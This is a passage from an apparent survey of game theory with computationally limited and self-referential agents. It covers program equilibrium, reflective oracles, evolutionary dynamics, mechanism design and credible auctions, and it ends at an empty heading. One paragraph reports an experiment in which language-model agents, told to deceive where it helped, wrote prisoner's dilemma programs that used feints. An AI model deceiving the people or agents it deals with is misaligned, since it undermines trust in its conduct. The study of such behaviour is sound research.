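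The models also leave out the player who selects the automaton, and selecting one can be harder than playing. Nachbar and Zame point out that every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, but that an automaton may be unable to find it. A Turing machine can always find it if it knows which automaton it faces. If it has to learn this by playing, the search can take very long. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that defects until the opponent plays a particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. If the automaton has 21 states, the sequence has 20 moves, and whatever strategy the opponent uses, at least one possible sequence would take more than a million rounds to find.

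### Charging for computation

Hacking objected to Savage that computing a remote digit of π could cost more than the prize for getting it right. Halpern and Pass (2014) give a similar example in *Algorithmic Rationality*. A player sees a random odd number. She can say whether it is prime, getting $2 if she is right and losing $1,000 if she is wrong, or she can decline to answer and get $1. In ordinary game theory she should work out the answer however long the number is, but most people would take the dollar once the number became long enough.

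In their model, each player chooses a Turing machine, and her utility depends on the machines' moves and on how complex each machine is for the input it receives. Complexity can mean running time, memory use, program length or the use of random numbers.

Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium no longer holds in this model. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, and each loses 1 from her payoff if her machine always makes the same move and 2 if it randomizes. A player who randomizes could do at least as well in the game by always making the best reply to her opponent's strategy, and she would lose 1 less. So nobody randomizes in equilibrium. But if both players make fixed moves, at least one of them would do better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show that equilibria exist again under certain conditions, such as when there is no deduction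 for randomizing.

They do not penalize players for the computation used to choose a machine. They consider this appropriate when players have enough experience to know how each machine performs. If they did penalize it, the player would need another procedure to decide how long to search, and that procedure would also require computation.

### Programs that cooperate

In an open-source game, players submit programs, and each program can read the other's code before moving. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Ann submits it, Bob gets 3 by submitting a copy and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so two copies form an equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

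Rubinstein describes how a program can compare its opponent's code with its own full text. The program contains a text that makes up most of its code, and an instruction to write that text down. It then checks that the opponent's code consists of the same instruction and the same text, in the right places. He also notes that the result generalizes. If each player in a two-player game has a move that would hold the other to no more than they get in a given outcome, then some pair of programs has that outcome as an equilibrium.

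Tennenholtz's program is brittle because it compares the programs' text rather than their behaviour. If Bob writes the same program with one variable renamed, the two programs defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2014 paper by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, replaces the comparison with a search for a proof. The new program cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

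Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "the two copies cooperate". Anyone reading the code can verify that if P is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so the copies cooperate. A practical program has to limit its search, but the argument still works if the limit is high enough. Differently written programs of this kind can also cooperate. An opponent cannot exploit the program, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will.

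The same reasoning shows that two copies of a program that sounds more generous will defect against each other. This program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If P is now "the two copies defect", the provability of P again makes it true. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) includes both kinds of program in a library of eight. Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, verified the outcome of every pairing. Some of the proofs were written by hand, and an agent built on language models produced the rest.

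In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs. They first tested whether models could understand such code by asking them to predict whether each of 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right in 87.6 per cent of cases, and in 84.2 per cent after the experimenters replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

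In the main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program to play a ten-round match of the prisoner's dilemma. Between matches, they saw each other's code and rewrote their own. There were ten runs of ten matches each. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the agents told to deceive wrote programs that used feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. Agents told to avoid deception relied mostly on defences against exploitation. The results were similar in a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid. All the agents used one model, so the experiment is weak evidence of how programs from different models would treat each other.

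In program equilibrium, each player's program reads the other's, which removes the assumption that nothing in the world anticipates a player's rule for choosing. But Ann and Bob still choose their programs from outside the model. Someone must also guarantee that the code each shows is the code that runs, since otherwise Bob could show Ann a cooperative program and run one that defects.

### Reflective oracles

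Fallenstein and colleagues object that classical game theory lists the players separately from the environment, though real players are ordinary physical objects, like rocks or clouds. In their model, the environment is a program that may contain any number of agents, and each agent treats the others as part of the environment.

Giving every machine access to the same reflective oracle avoids the diagonal argument. A machine can query the oracle about whether a machine M, which may itself use the oracle, returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and always answers no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

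Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether the machine itself will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the machine would always return 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the machine would always return 1. The only consistent possibility is that the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle answers yes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can answer consistently for all machines at once, using a generalization of the kind of fixed-point theorem used to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

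An agent with two actions uses the oracle to find out which has the higher expected utility. In matching pennies, Ann should choose heads if Bob's probability of choosing heads is above 1/2, and tails if it is below 1/2. Bob should do the reverse. If Bob's probability of heads were above 1/2, the oracle's answer would lead Ann to choose heads for certain, so Bob would choose tails for certain, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 also leads to a contradiction. Bob's probability must therefore be 1/2, and so must Ann's. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

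In any finite game with rational payoffs, agents who choose this way also play a Nash equilibrium, and for each Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads them to play it. They reach only Nash equilibria, rather than the larger set of correlated equilibria, because the oracle's random answers are independent of one another. Like the common prior in Aumann's model, the oracle must be the same for all the players, and nothing they do determines which one they have. Binmore asked which equilibrium players will reach, and here the answer depends on which oracle they share.

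Each agent also evaluates an action by varying its own output while holding the other agents' programs fixed. Two identical agents of this kind therefore defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein and colleagues build this rule, the one used in causal decision theory, into the agents' model of the world rather than deriving it from the physics of the environment.

No Turing machine can compute a reflective oracle. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that one such oracle is limit-computable, so a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to the right value, but it cannot compute how close the current guess is.

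They use the oracle to study players who have to learn how their opponents behave. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition they called a grain of truth. It is hard to meet because the strategies a player considers possible must include the best replies of opponents who are reasoning about her in the same way. Nachbar (1996) pointed out that predicting well and choosing well can conflict. For example, if Ann and Bob each give positive probability to every computable strategy and to no others, Ann's best strategy will generally not be computable, so Bob will give it no probability.

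Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains all the computable ones and the best replies to every reasonable prior over the class. Bayesian players who know the repeated game and have beliefs over this class come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. The result also holds for players who do not know the game if they use Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, a player picks one hypothesis at random, according to her current probabilities, and acts for a time as if it were true.

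They also apply the oracle to an agent that, like joint AIXI, predicts its own actions. The agent can then hold consistent beliefs about its own policy, because that policy belongs to the class of strategies it has beliefs about.

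## Populations of strategies in place of deliberating players

A player who submits a program has still chosen it, and choosing it well can take a lot of computing. In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash described how people could reach an equilibrium with very little reasoning, which he called the mass-action interpretation. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar, notes that this interpretation appears in none of his publications and that few people knew of it until shortly before the seminar.

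### Nash's mass action

Suppose a country has many tenants and many small gas firms, and every evening each tenant is paired at random with a firm to play the gas game. The players need not know the payoff table or reason about each other, as long as they notice how well each option has worked out. Nash assumed that the share of people using each strategy is stable on average. He also assumed that people on the two sides do not coordinate, so multiplying their shares gives the probability of each combination of moves. Once people have learned the payoff from each option, they use only the best ones, and the shares then form a Nash equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium of the gas game describes a country where half the tenants heat and a third of the firms buy extra gas, without anybody having to randomize.

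The argument shows that a population is at an equilibrium once it has settled down, but not that it will settle down. In the gas game, the population would not stay at the mixed equilibrium. If slightly more than half the tenants heat, buying extra gas becomes the better choice for firms. More firms then buy it, which makes heating more attractive, and the population moves towards the equilibrium where every tenant heats and every firm buys.

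### Hawks and doves

Biologists reasoned about populations this way before they used game theory. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher explained why many species have about as many males as females. Every child has one father and one mother, so if there is one male for every four females, the average male has four times as many offspring as the average female. Parents who tend to have sons then have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until the numbers are equal.

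The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* credits Richard Lewontin with the first explicit use of game theory in evolutionary biology, in 1961. The evolutionarily stable strategy, which became the standard idea, spread widely after John Maynard Smith and George Price published "The Logic of Animal Conflict" in 1973. They wanted to explain why animals of the same species often fight with restraint.

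A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it resists any small group of mutants using another. Let E(A, B) be the payoff from using A against B. Then A is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy B, either

- E(A, A) > E(B, A), or
- E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B).

Mutants are rare at first, so nearly all their opponents use A, and the first condition usually determines whether they spread. Mutants that do as well against A as A does against itself could still spread by chance, and the second condition rules this out. An evolutionarily stable strategy is always a best reply to itself, so two players who use it are in a Nash equilibrium. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Maynard Smith and Price did not know of this connection at first.

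The standard example is the hawk-dove game. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2, measured in expected offspring. A hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, and an injury costs 4. A dove makes threatening displays but retreats from a fight. Two hawks have equal chances of winning and of injury, so each expects (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Two doves expect half the prize each. The table gives the payoff to the animal in the row:

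| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A hawk in a population of doves does better than the doves, and a dove in a population of hawks does better than the hawks, so neither strategy is stable on its own. If the share of hawks is p, a hawk's average payoff is −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p, and a dove's is 1 − p. The two payoffs are equal when half the population are hawks.

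Alternatively, each animal could behave as a hawk half the time. Any mutant does as well against this strategy as the strategy does against itself, so the second condition applies. If the mutant behaves as a hawk with probability b, the original strategy gets 1.5 − 2b against it, while the mutant gets 1 − 2b² against another mutant. The difference is 2(b − 1/2)², which is positive unless b is 1/2, so the mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable.

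At this equilibrium, each animal gets 1/2 on average, although each would get 1 if all were doves. Animals can avoid this loss if they can tell which of them arrived first. Suppose an animal acts as a hawk if it arrived first and as a dove otherwise, a strategy Maynard Smith called "bourgeois". It gets an average of 1 against its own kind, while a hawk or a dove gets only 1/2 against it. The order of arrival coordinates the animals' actions, as the traffic officer does for Ann and Bob at the bridge, so animals without beliefs about each other can play a correlated equilibrium.

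### The replicator equation

The definition of evolutionary stability does not describe how a population changes. In 1978, Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker supplied an equation for this, now called the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (payoff of strategy i − average payoff),

where xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i. In the biological version, each animal inherits its strategy from a single parent, and its payoff is its number of surviving offspring. The equation can also describe people who copy others who are doing better. It resembles the rule by which the man in Damascus made up his mind, with shares of a population in place of one person's probabilities.

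For hawks and doves, the equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). When 10 per cent are hawks, a hawk gets 1.7 and a dove 0.9, so the share of hawks rises. When 90 per cent are hawks, a hawk gets −0.7 and a dove 0.1, so the share of hawks falls. Any population that contains both types approaches an even split between them.

Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator equation, because all the strategies in use have the same payoff. But a rest point need not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, a population of doves stays as it is only because it contains no hawks that could multiply. The economist Jörgen Weibull, in Kuhn and colleagues, considers a broad class of imitation rules that includes the replicator equation. He shows that a rest point is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy is present, if the population stays close to it after any small disturbance, or if a population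 that starts with every strategy present converges to it. If people can also adopt unused strategies with above-average payoffs, every rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

These results do not guarantee convergence. Suppose a population plays rock-paper-scissors, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. The average payoffs of the three strategies always add up to zero, and the population's average payoff is also zero. The three growth rates therefore add up to zero, so the product of the three shares never changes. If the shares start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the product is 0.03. At the only Nash equilibrium, each share is 1/3 and the product is about 0.037, so the population never reaches the equilibrium and circles around it forever. If the loser gets −2 instead, the circles widen until almost everyone is using the same strategy at any given time.

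Under the replicator equation, strictly dominated strategies die out if every strategy is present at the start. In the prisoner's dilemma with random pairing, a cooperator always gets at least 1 less than a defector, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by at least 63 per cent per unit of time. The elimination of dominated strategies depends on the rule by which strategies spread, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a general result. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm proved in 2011 that, under many rules that let people take up unused strategies, dominated strategies survive in some games. Their example is rock-paper-scissors with an added copy of one strategy, whose payoff is always slightly lower than the original's. As the population cycles, the copy's payoff repeatedly rises above the average, so people keep adopting it.

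Sexual reproduction adds another difficulty because offspring mix the genes of two parents. In the 1960s, the geneticist P. A. P. Moran studied traits that depend on two genes and found cases where average fitness falls until the population reaches equilibrium. Parents with good combinations of genes do not reliably pass them on, so selection can leave a population somewhere other than a Nash equilibrium. The economist Reinhard Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein, in Kuhn and colleagues, compare such a population to a streetcar at a temporary stop, waiting until a new mutation moves it on. They proved, for a standard two-gene model, that the last stop must be a Nash equilibrium. They did not establish how long a population takes to get there, or whether it ever does.

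### Strategies that meet their own kind

So far, everyone has had the same chance of meeting a cooperator or a hawk. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, dropped this assumption and argued that Jeffrey's theory is then the right framework. Under random pairing, we average a strategy's possible payoffs using the shares of the whole population as weights, much as Savage weights consequences by probabilities that do not depend on the act. If encounters are correlated, we use the shares among the opponents that users of that strategy meet, similar to the way Jeffrey uses probabilities given the act.

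In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player meets their own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If x is the share of cooperators, the average payoffs are

- cooperator: 3r + (1 − r) · 3x
- defector: r + (1 − r) · (1 + 4x).

Cooperators do better if 3r − 1 > (1 − r)x. When they are very rare, x is close to 0, so they can invade if r is above 1/3. The condition is hardest to meet when nearly everyone cooperates, but it still holds if r is above 1/2, so cooperation then takes over from any mixed starting point. If r is between 1/3 and 1/2, the population settles at a mixture. If r is 0.4, for example, a third of the players cooperate and everyone's average payoff is 1.8.

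Cooperation wins here even though defection strictly dominates it, because the probability of each column depends on the row. For the same reason, dominance was misleading for the driver who had to decide whether to pay the vandal.

Decision theorists disagree about whether a choice in Newcomb's problem should count as evidence. A population model does not have to settle this, because its conditional probabilities are the rates at which the types meet. The calculation depends on whether cooperators meet each other more often than chance, whether because they live near relatives or because they recognize one another. The model takes this correlation, r, as given. If defectors seek out cooperators, the correlation is reversed and cooperation does even worse than under random meeting. Explaining cooperation this way therefore requires independent evidence about who meets whom.

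### Games that change their own payoffs

Evolutionary game theory removes the player who chooses, but the modeller still supplies the list of strategies and the payoff table. The replicator equation cannot create a strategy that the population lacks, so any mutant has to come from the modeller's list. If the strategies are automata, a limit on their number of states restricts which mutants can appear. The payoff table also stays fixed, so a territory worth 2 in the hawk-dove game is still worth 2 however earlier contests changed it.

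Some models let strategies change the environment that determines the payoffs. *Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of Bimatrix Games* (2022) gives repeated waves of COVID-19 infections as an example of the oscillations that can result. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin and Weitz, 2019) studies shared resources that people deplete by acting in their own interest.

We can work out a simple version for a fishery. Let n be its condition, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full), and let x be the share of fishers who cooperate by limiting their catch. When the fishery is full, the fishers play a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, so defecting pays exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the other does. When it is exhausted, the payoffs of the two strategies are the other way round. In between, cooperating pays 1 − 2n more than defecting. If the fishery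 recovers whenever more than half the fishers cooperate, we can write

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(2x − 1).

The growth rate of x(1 − x) is (1 − 2x)(1 − 2n), and that of n(1 − n) is (2x − 1)(1 − 2n). These rates sum to zero, so the product x(1 − x)n(1 − n) stays constant and the fishery repeats the same cycle forever. Suppose the fishery starts half full, with 90 per cent of the fishers cooperating. It grows until it is 90 per cent full, when cooperation has fallen to half. The fishery then shrinks, and cooperation keeps falling until it reaches 10 per cent, when the fishery is half full again. Once the fishery is less than half full, cooperators have the higher payoff, so they spread while it is still shrinking. When they again make up half the fishers, the fishery is at its low point of 10 per cent and begins to recover.

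Lin and Weitz call this kind of cycle an "oscillatory tragedy of the commons". The cycle repeats exactly because of the conserved product, and *Evolutionary Game Dynamics for Two Interacting Populations under Environmental Feedback* (2018) notes that the single-population model has such constants of motion. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) explains that with other payoffs, the cycles can widen until the resource swings between very low and very high values. In *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), the resource varies from place to place, and the oscillations give way to a steady state if the resource responds quickly enough to players' actions.

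In these models, the payoffs change with the population's behaviour, but the rule connecting fishing to the condition of the fishery still comes from outside the model, as does any attempt to manage the fishery. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* cites research that treats incentives as a control that someone can set optimally, and whoever sets it is not one of the fishers.

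### Explanation without advice

A theory of which habits spread doesn't settle whether a tenant should heat her room. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players in evolutionary game theory don't choose their strategies, and each is "programmed" to play one. Selection can even favour behaviour that a decision theorist would advise against. If r is 0.6, everyone ends up cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. But a cooperator who could defect without changing whom she met would get 5 instead of 3, so she should defect according to causal decision theory.

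Binmore hoped that selection would explain why people often behave as the theory of rational choice advises. He applied selection to memes, which are ideas, norms and rules of thumb that people pick up from each other by imitation or education. He argued that people with inconsistent preferences are sometimes wrong, which puts them at a disadvantage, and that the memes responsible for the inconsistency will therefore spread less. Selection would then lead people to maximize expected utility.

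The economist Robert Sugden objected that this confuses the success of a meme with the success of the person who has it. A gene can spread because it is useful in most combinations, even though some animals inherit a combination that harms them. Similarly, a person may pick up several successful memes that together lead to inconsistent choices. On his view, how closely people's behaviour matches the theory is an empirical question.

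A more modest reply is that population models can inform a decision without determining it. They can supply the probabilities of other players' moves, which Bayesian rationality does not specify. If a tenant knows that only a quarter of the firms she might meet buy extra gas, she can use 1/4 as her probability. Turning the heating on is then worth 0.25 · 3 = 0.75 to her, and leaving it off is worth 1, so she should leave it off. This advice comes from expected utility, and it works because one tenant's choice has almost no effect on the firms.

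## Who enforces the rules: the designer as a player in mechanism design

A government that wanted to end the fishery's cycles could change the game, for example by fining fishers who exceed a quota. Economists call this mechanism design. They start from an outcome someone wants and look for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. A mechanism consists of the moves people may make and the outcome of each combination of moves.

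The designer usually lacks information that the participants have. Suppose a seller has a painting that one bidder values at $100 and another at $60, but she knows neither number. She could hold a sealed second-price auction, in which each bidder submits one secret bid and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays, so he can do no better than to bid what the painting is worth to him. If both bidders do this, the first gets the painting for $60.

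This auction is a direct mechanism, because it only asks people to report what they know. According to the revelation principle, a designer can restrict herself to direct mechanisms in which telling the truth is an equilibrium. Given any other mechanism, she could ask the participants for their information and then make the moves that each of them would have made. A participant who lied would only make her play a different strategy for him, and he had no reason to switch strategies in the original mechanism. The argument depends on the designer using the reports as she promised. In the standard theory she cannot do otherwise, because she has no moves after announcing the rules.

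### Legal and illegal moves

Leonid Hurwicz, one of the field's founders, devoted his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), to the problem of enforcement. He began by distinguishing a game from a game form, which is another name for a mechanism. A game form connects strategies to physical outcomes, such as George W. Bush winning the 2000 election, while a game connects strategies to payoffs, which also depend on how people feel about the outcomes. Legislators can change payoffs only by changing the game form.

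A game form lists only legal strategies. Hurwicz added the illegal ones that people could carry out, with their real consequences, and called the result the true game. In the gas game, the firm gets 2 at the equilibrium where the tenant heats and it buys extra gas. If the firm could get 4 by buying the gas, breaking its contract and charging the tenant emergency prices, this equilibrium of the legal game would not be an equilibrium of the true game. A fine of 3 would make it an equilibrium again, if someone catches the firm every time and collects the money.

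Hurwicz therefore rejected the common claim that Nash equilibria are self-enforcing. A player at an equilibrium cannot gain by switching to another legal strategy, but might still gain by switching to an illegal one. Equilibria also do not implement themselves, because somebody has to produce the outcomes. A law on old-age pensions has no effect until an agency finds the money, checks who is entitled to it and pays them.

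He considered calling enforcement successful when some legal strategy dominates each illegal one in the true game. He thought this too strict, because a normally law-abiding person may not want to obey the rules when everyone else is breaking them.

### The regress of guardians

If guards enforce the rules, other guards may have to watch them, and so on without end. Leonid Hurwicz took the title of his Nobel lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?", from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over wives because nobody could trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz observed that people do enforce many rules fairly well, and he looked for ways the regress could stop.

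Some devices enforce a rule without a guard, such as the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some people also have ethics that rule out corruption and enough power or respect to discipline others. Hurwicz called them "intervenors" and thought that well-run societies try to pick their judges from among them.

He did not think enforcement had to depend on such people. If the police and their supervisors are corrupt, the voters they guard can remove the supervisors, provided the supervisors are elected. Ambition can have the same effect. In one case he described, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation that advanced their own careers.

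Hurwicz also imagined a circle of three guards. The first watches a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. The circle is finite, but it works only if being watched makes a guard honest, as Hurwicz assumed. If the three agreed to divide the treasure, each would see the theft and none would report it. His other answers also have limits, since somebody has to install the spikes, and voters need free elections and news of the corruption. He gave Prohibition in the United States as an example of a law that nobody managed to enforce.

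### Institutions inside a larger game

Roger Myerson, who shared the prize with Hurwicz, looked for a condition under which the players enforce the rules on each other. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) starts with a game of chess. Either player could grab the other's king at any time, but this would damage his reputation in "the larger game of life". Myerson argues that chess is not an equilibrium of the larger game, because an equilibrium would specify every move on the board, whereas the rules of chess leave the players a choice.

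He uses a curb set instead, which is short for "closed under rational behavior". Give each player i a set of legal strategies within a larger set of possible ones. The legal game is enforceable if, for every combination c₋ᵢ of legal strategies by the others and every illegal strategy dᵢ, player i has some legal strategy cᵢ with

Uᵢ(cᵢ, c₋ᵢ) > Uᵢ(dᵢ, c₋ᵢ).

Anyone who expects the others to obey the rules then does best by obeying too. The condition requires nothing of people who expect the others to cheat, which addresses Hurwicz's worry about the stricter definition. The police and the courts are players whose legal strategies can include punishing those who break the rules.

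A large true game may contain many such sets. The United States Constitution is a written text, and anyone could write different rules and act on them. Others would treat this as treason, but only because they accept the existing Constitution. Myerson compares the choice of a constitution to a game with several equilibria, in which people settle on a focal point, an option that stands out because of culture or tradition. The economist Thomas Schelling had introduced focal points to explain how people choose among equilibria, and Myerson extends the idea to curb sets.

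The officials still need a reason to do their jobs. Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that an official stays honest only if exposure would cost him at least the profit from abusing his office divided by the chance of exposure. If a bribe is worth $10,000 and the chance of exposure is 1 in 20, he must stand to lose at least $200,000. A high office must therefore be worth a lot to the official who holds it, which tempts the leader to convict an honest official and sell the post to somebody else.

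In Myerson's own model, a leader cannot see whether a governor is misbehaving, but he can see crises in her province, which are more frequent when she misbehaves. If misbehaving is worth 6 a year to her and raises the expected number of crises from one a year to three, each crisis must reduce her future rewards by 3 to deter her. Once her remaining rewards are small, a further penalty would make her rebel. The leader then has to put her on trial, with set probabilities of dismissal and reinstatement. He would rather dismiss her every time, so other high officials have to witness the trial. If he cheats her, they stop trusting his promises to them and misbehave or rebel.

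The guards then guard one another, with no need for an outside enforcer. This depends on the officials hearing the same evidence and losing trust together. Myerson expects them to do so because a faction whose members could not act together would soon lose power to another. His model does not settle which constitution a society will have, since that depends on expectations that the payoffs do not determine.

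### Designers who cannot bind themselves

Other economists have made the designer a player by taking away her power to commit. In *The theory of implementation when the planner is a player* (Baliga, Corchon and Sjostrom, 1997), a planner replaces the outcome function. The other players, who know everything relevant, send her messages simultaneously, and she then does what she thinks best given her beliefs. Suppose a mayor asks two districts which of them needs a clinic more. If she could bind herself, she could threaten to build nothing when their answers conflict. Without that power, her threat is not credible, because she would still want to build the clinic somewhere. What she does depends on how she interprets the messages, including ones she did not expect, so Baliga and colleagues analyze the problem as a signaling game.

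The revelation principle also has to change. Suppose a garage owner rents a space to a driver for two months. Sixty per cent of drivers value a month's parking at $20 and the rest at $10. If the owner could commit to charging $20 in both months, she would collect an average of 0.6 · 40 = $24 per driver. Now suppose she can commit only to the current month's price and asks for $15 in the first month.

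A driver who pays $15 reveals that he values the space at $20, so she charges him $20 in the second month. If every high-value driver paid, only low-value drivers would refuse, and she would offer them the second month for $10. A high-value driver would then gain $10 by refusing and only $5 by paying. In equilibrium, only a third of the high-value drivers pay. Half of those who refuse are then high-value drivers, so she expects $10 from each refuser in the second month whether she asks for $10 or $20. If she asks for each price half the time, a high-value driver gains $5 on average whether he pays in the first month or refuses.

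Her average income is 0.2 · 15 + 0.2 · 20 + 0.8 · 10 = $15. She would earn more by charging everyone $10 in the first month, learning nothing, and then charging $20, for an average of 10 + 0.6 · 20 = $22.

Bester and Strausz's *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (2001) proves that a designer facing one person can still use a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is among that person's best strategies. But the person may not always report truthfully, just as the high-value drivers reveal themselves only a third of the time. With several participants, even this result can fail. According to Evans and Reiche's *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, payments agreed in advance restore it if only one participant has private information, but not if several do.

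Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, recover full truthfulness by controlling what the designer learns. In their model, the designer can commit to a mechanism for only one period at a time. The participant reports privately to the mechanism, which issues an outcome and a public message. They prove that the message can always be a belief about the participant's type. In the garage, every driver would report his value truthfully. After a report of $20, the mechanism would announce "certainly $20" a third of the time and "equally likely to be $20 or $10" otherwise. After a report of $10, it would always make the second announcement.

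Whatever the owner does next month must now also be best for her given the announced belief. In *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (2019), Doval and Skreta formally connect this constraint to time inconsistency, the problem of planners whose later choices depart from their own best plan. The owner is now a player, but she must not see the driver's report. A separate device has to receive the report, keep it secret and choose the announcement at random with the right odds. The model assumes that she can bind herself to such a device for a month.

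### An invented bid of $99

The seller of the painting can cheat in a simpler way. After opening the sealed bids of $100 and $60, she can tell the winner that the other bid was $99. He then pays $99 instead of $60, so she gains $39, and he can't detect the lie because a rival might well have bid $99. An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

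Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, assume that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately, as if by telephone. A deviation from the rules is safe if what each bidder observes could also have happened under honest play, for some values of the other bidders. An auction is credible if no safe deviation raises the auctioneer's expected revenue.

Their trilemma concerns auctions of a single object in which only the winner pays. Each bidder knows his own value, and the values are independent draws from the same distribution. This distribution must be regular, meaning that v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) rises with v, where F(v) is the probability of a value of at most v and f is the density. The auction must also be optimal, so that no other auction in which bidders take part voluntarily and play an equilibrium has a higher expected revenue. It is static if each bidder moves once without learning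 what the others did, and strategy-proof if his strategy is best whatever the others do. An optimal auction can have any two of the three properties, but not all three:

| Properties | Optimal auction |
|---|---|
| Static and strategy-proof | Second-price, with a reserve price |
| Static and credible | First-price, with a reserve price |
| Strategy-proof and credible | Ascending, with a reserve price |

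In each case, the auction in the table is essentially the only one. For the ascending auction, Akbarpour and Li assume a finite list of possible values and further technical conditions, for example on how the auction breaks ties.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays his own bid, so the seller has nothing to exaggerate. The ascending auction is credible only because its reserve price is already the best one for the seller. Suppose values are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and the painting is worth nothing to her, so her best reserve price is $50. If the second bidder drops out at $60, she could pretend that he is still bidding, but she knows only that the first bidder's value is between $60 and $100. If she pushes the price to $70, the first bidder stays in with probability 30/40, so she expects 0.75 · 70 = $52.50 instead of a certain $60. With no reserve price, she would gain from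 fake bids. If the second bidder dropped out at $20, pushing the price to $50 would bring in an expected 50 · 50/80 = $31.25 instead of a certain $20.

The economist William Vickrey suggested having a third party with no stake in the result handle the bids. Akbarpour and Li answer that auction houses take a commission on the sale price, and that someone without a stake has little reason to work hard. A seller's reputation helps only if bidders eventually notice the cheating. Bidders could expose the invented $99 bid by comparing notes afterwards, but if even one of them keeps his bid to himself, the seller can claim the $99 bid was his.

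The auctioneer in this model still has fewer moves than a real one. Akbarpour and Li don't let the auctioneer hire pickpockets to raise revenue or sell counterfeits to several winners at once. In Hurwicz's terms, they include in the game the illegal moves that no bidder can detect and leave the others to the courts.

Their result for first-price auctions also requires that bidders know the reserve price the seller ought to set. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives the seller a private cost of selling, and her best reserve price depends on that cost. In the paper's example, each of two bidders is equally likely to value the object at 1 or 2. A seller with a cost of 0 should set a reserve price of 1, and a high-value bidder then bids 5/3. A seller with a cost of 0.7 should set a reserve price of 2. If the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder has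 bid 5/3, she can still tell the second bidder that her reserve price is 2. Half the time he values the object at 2 and pays that price. Otherwise she still has the first bid, so she expects about 1.83 instead of 1.67. Bidders who foresee this will bid less, so the seller ends up worse off because she cannot bind herself.

Banchio and colleagues prove that when costs and values vary continuously, no static auction is both optimal and credible, but the ascending auction still is. Publicly announcing the reserve price would make the first-price auction credible again, though the seller could still collude with one bidder before announcing it.

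### Cryptographic commitments and blockchains

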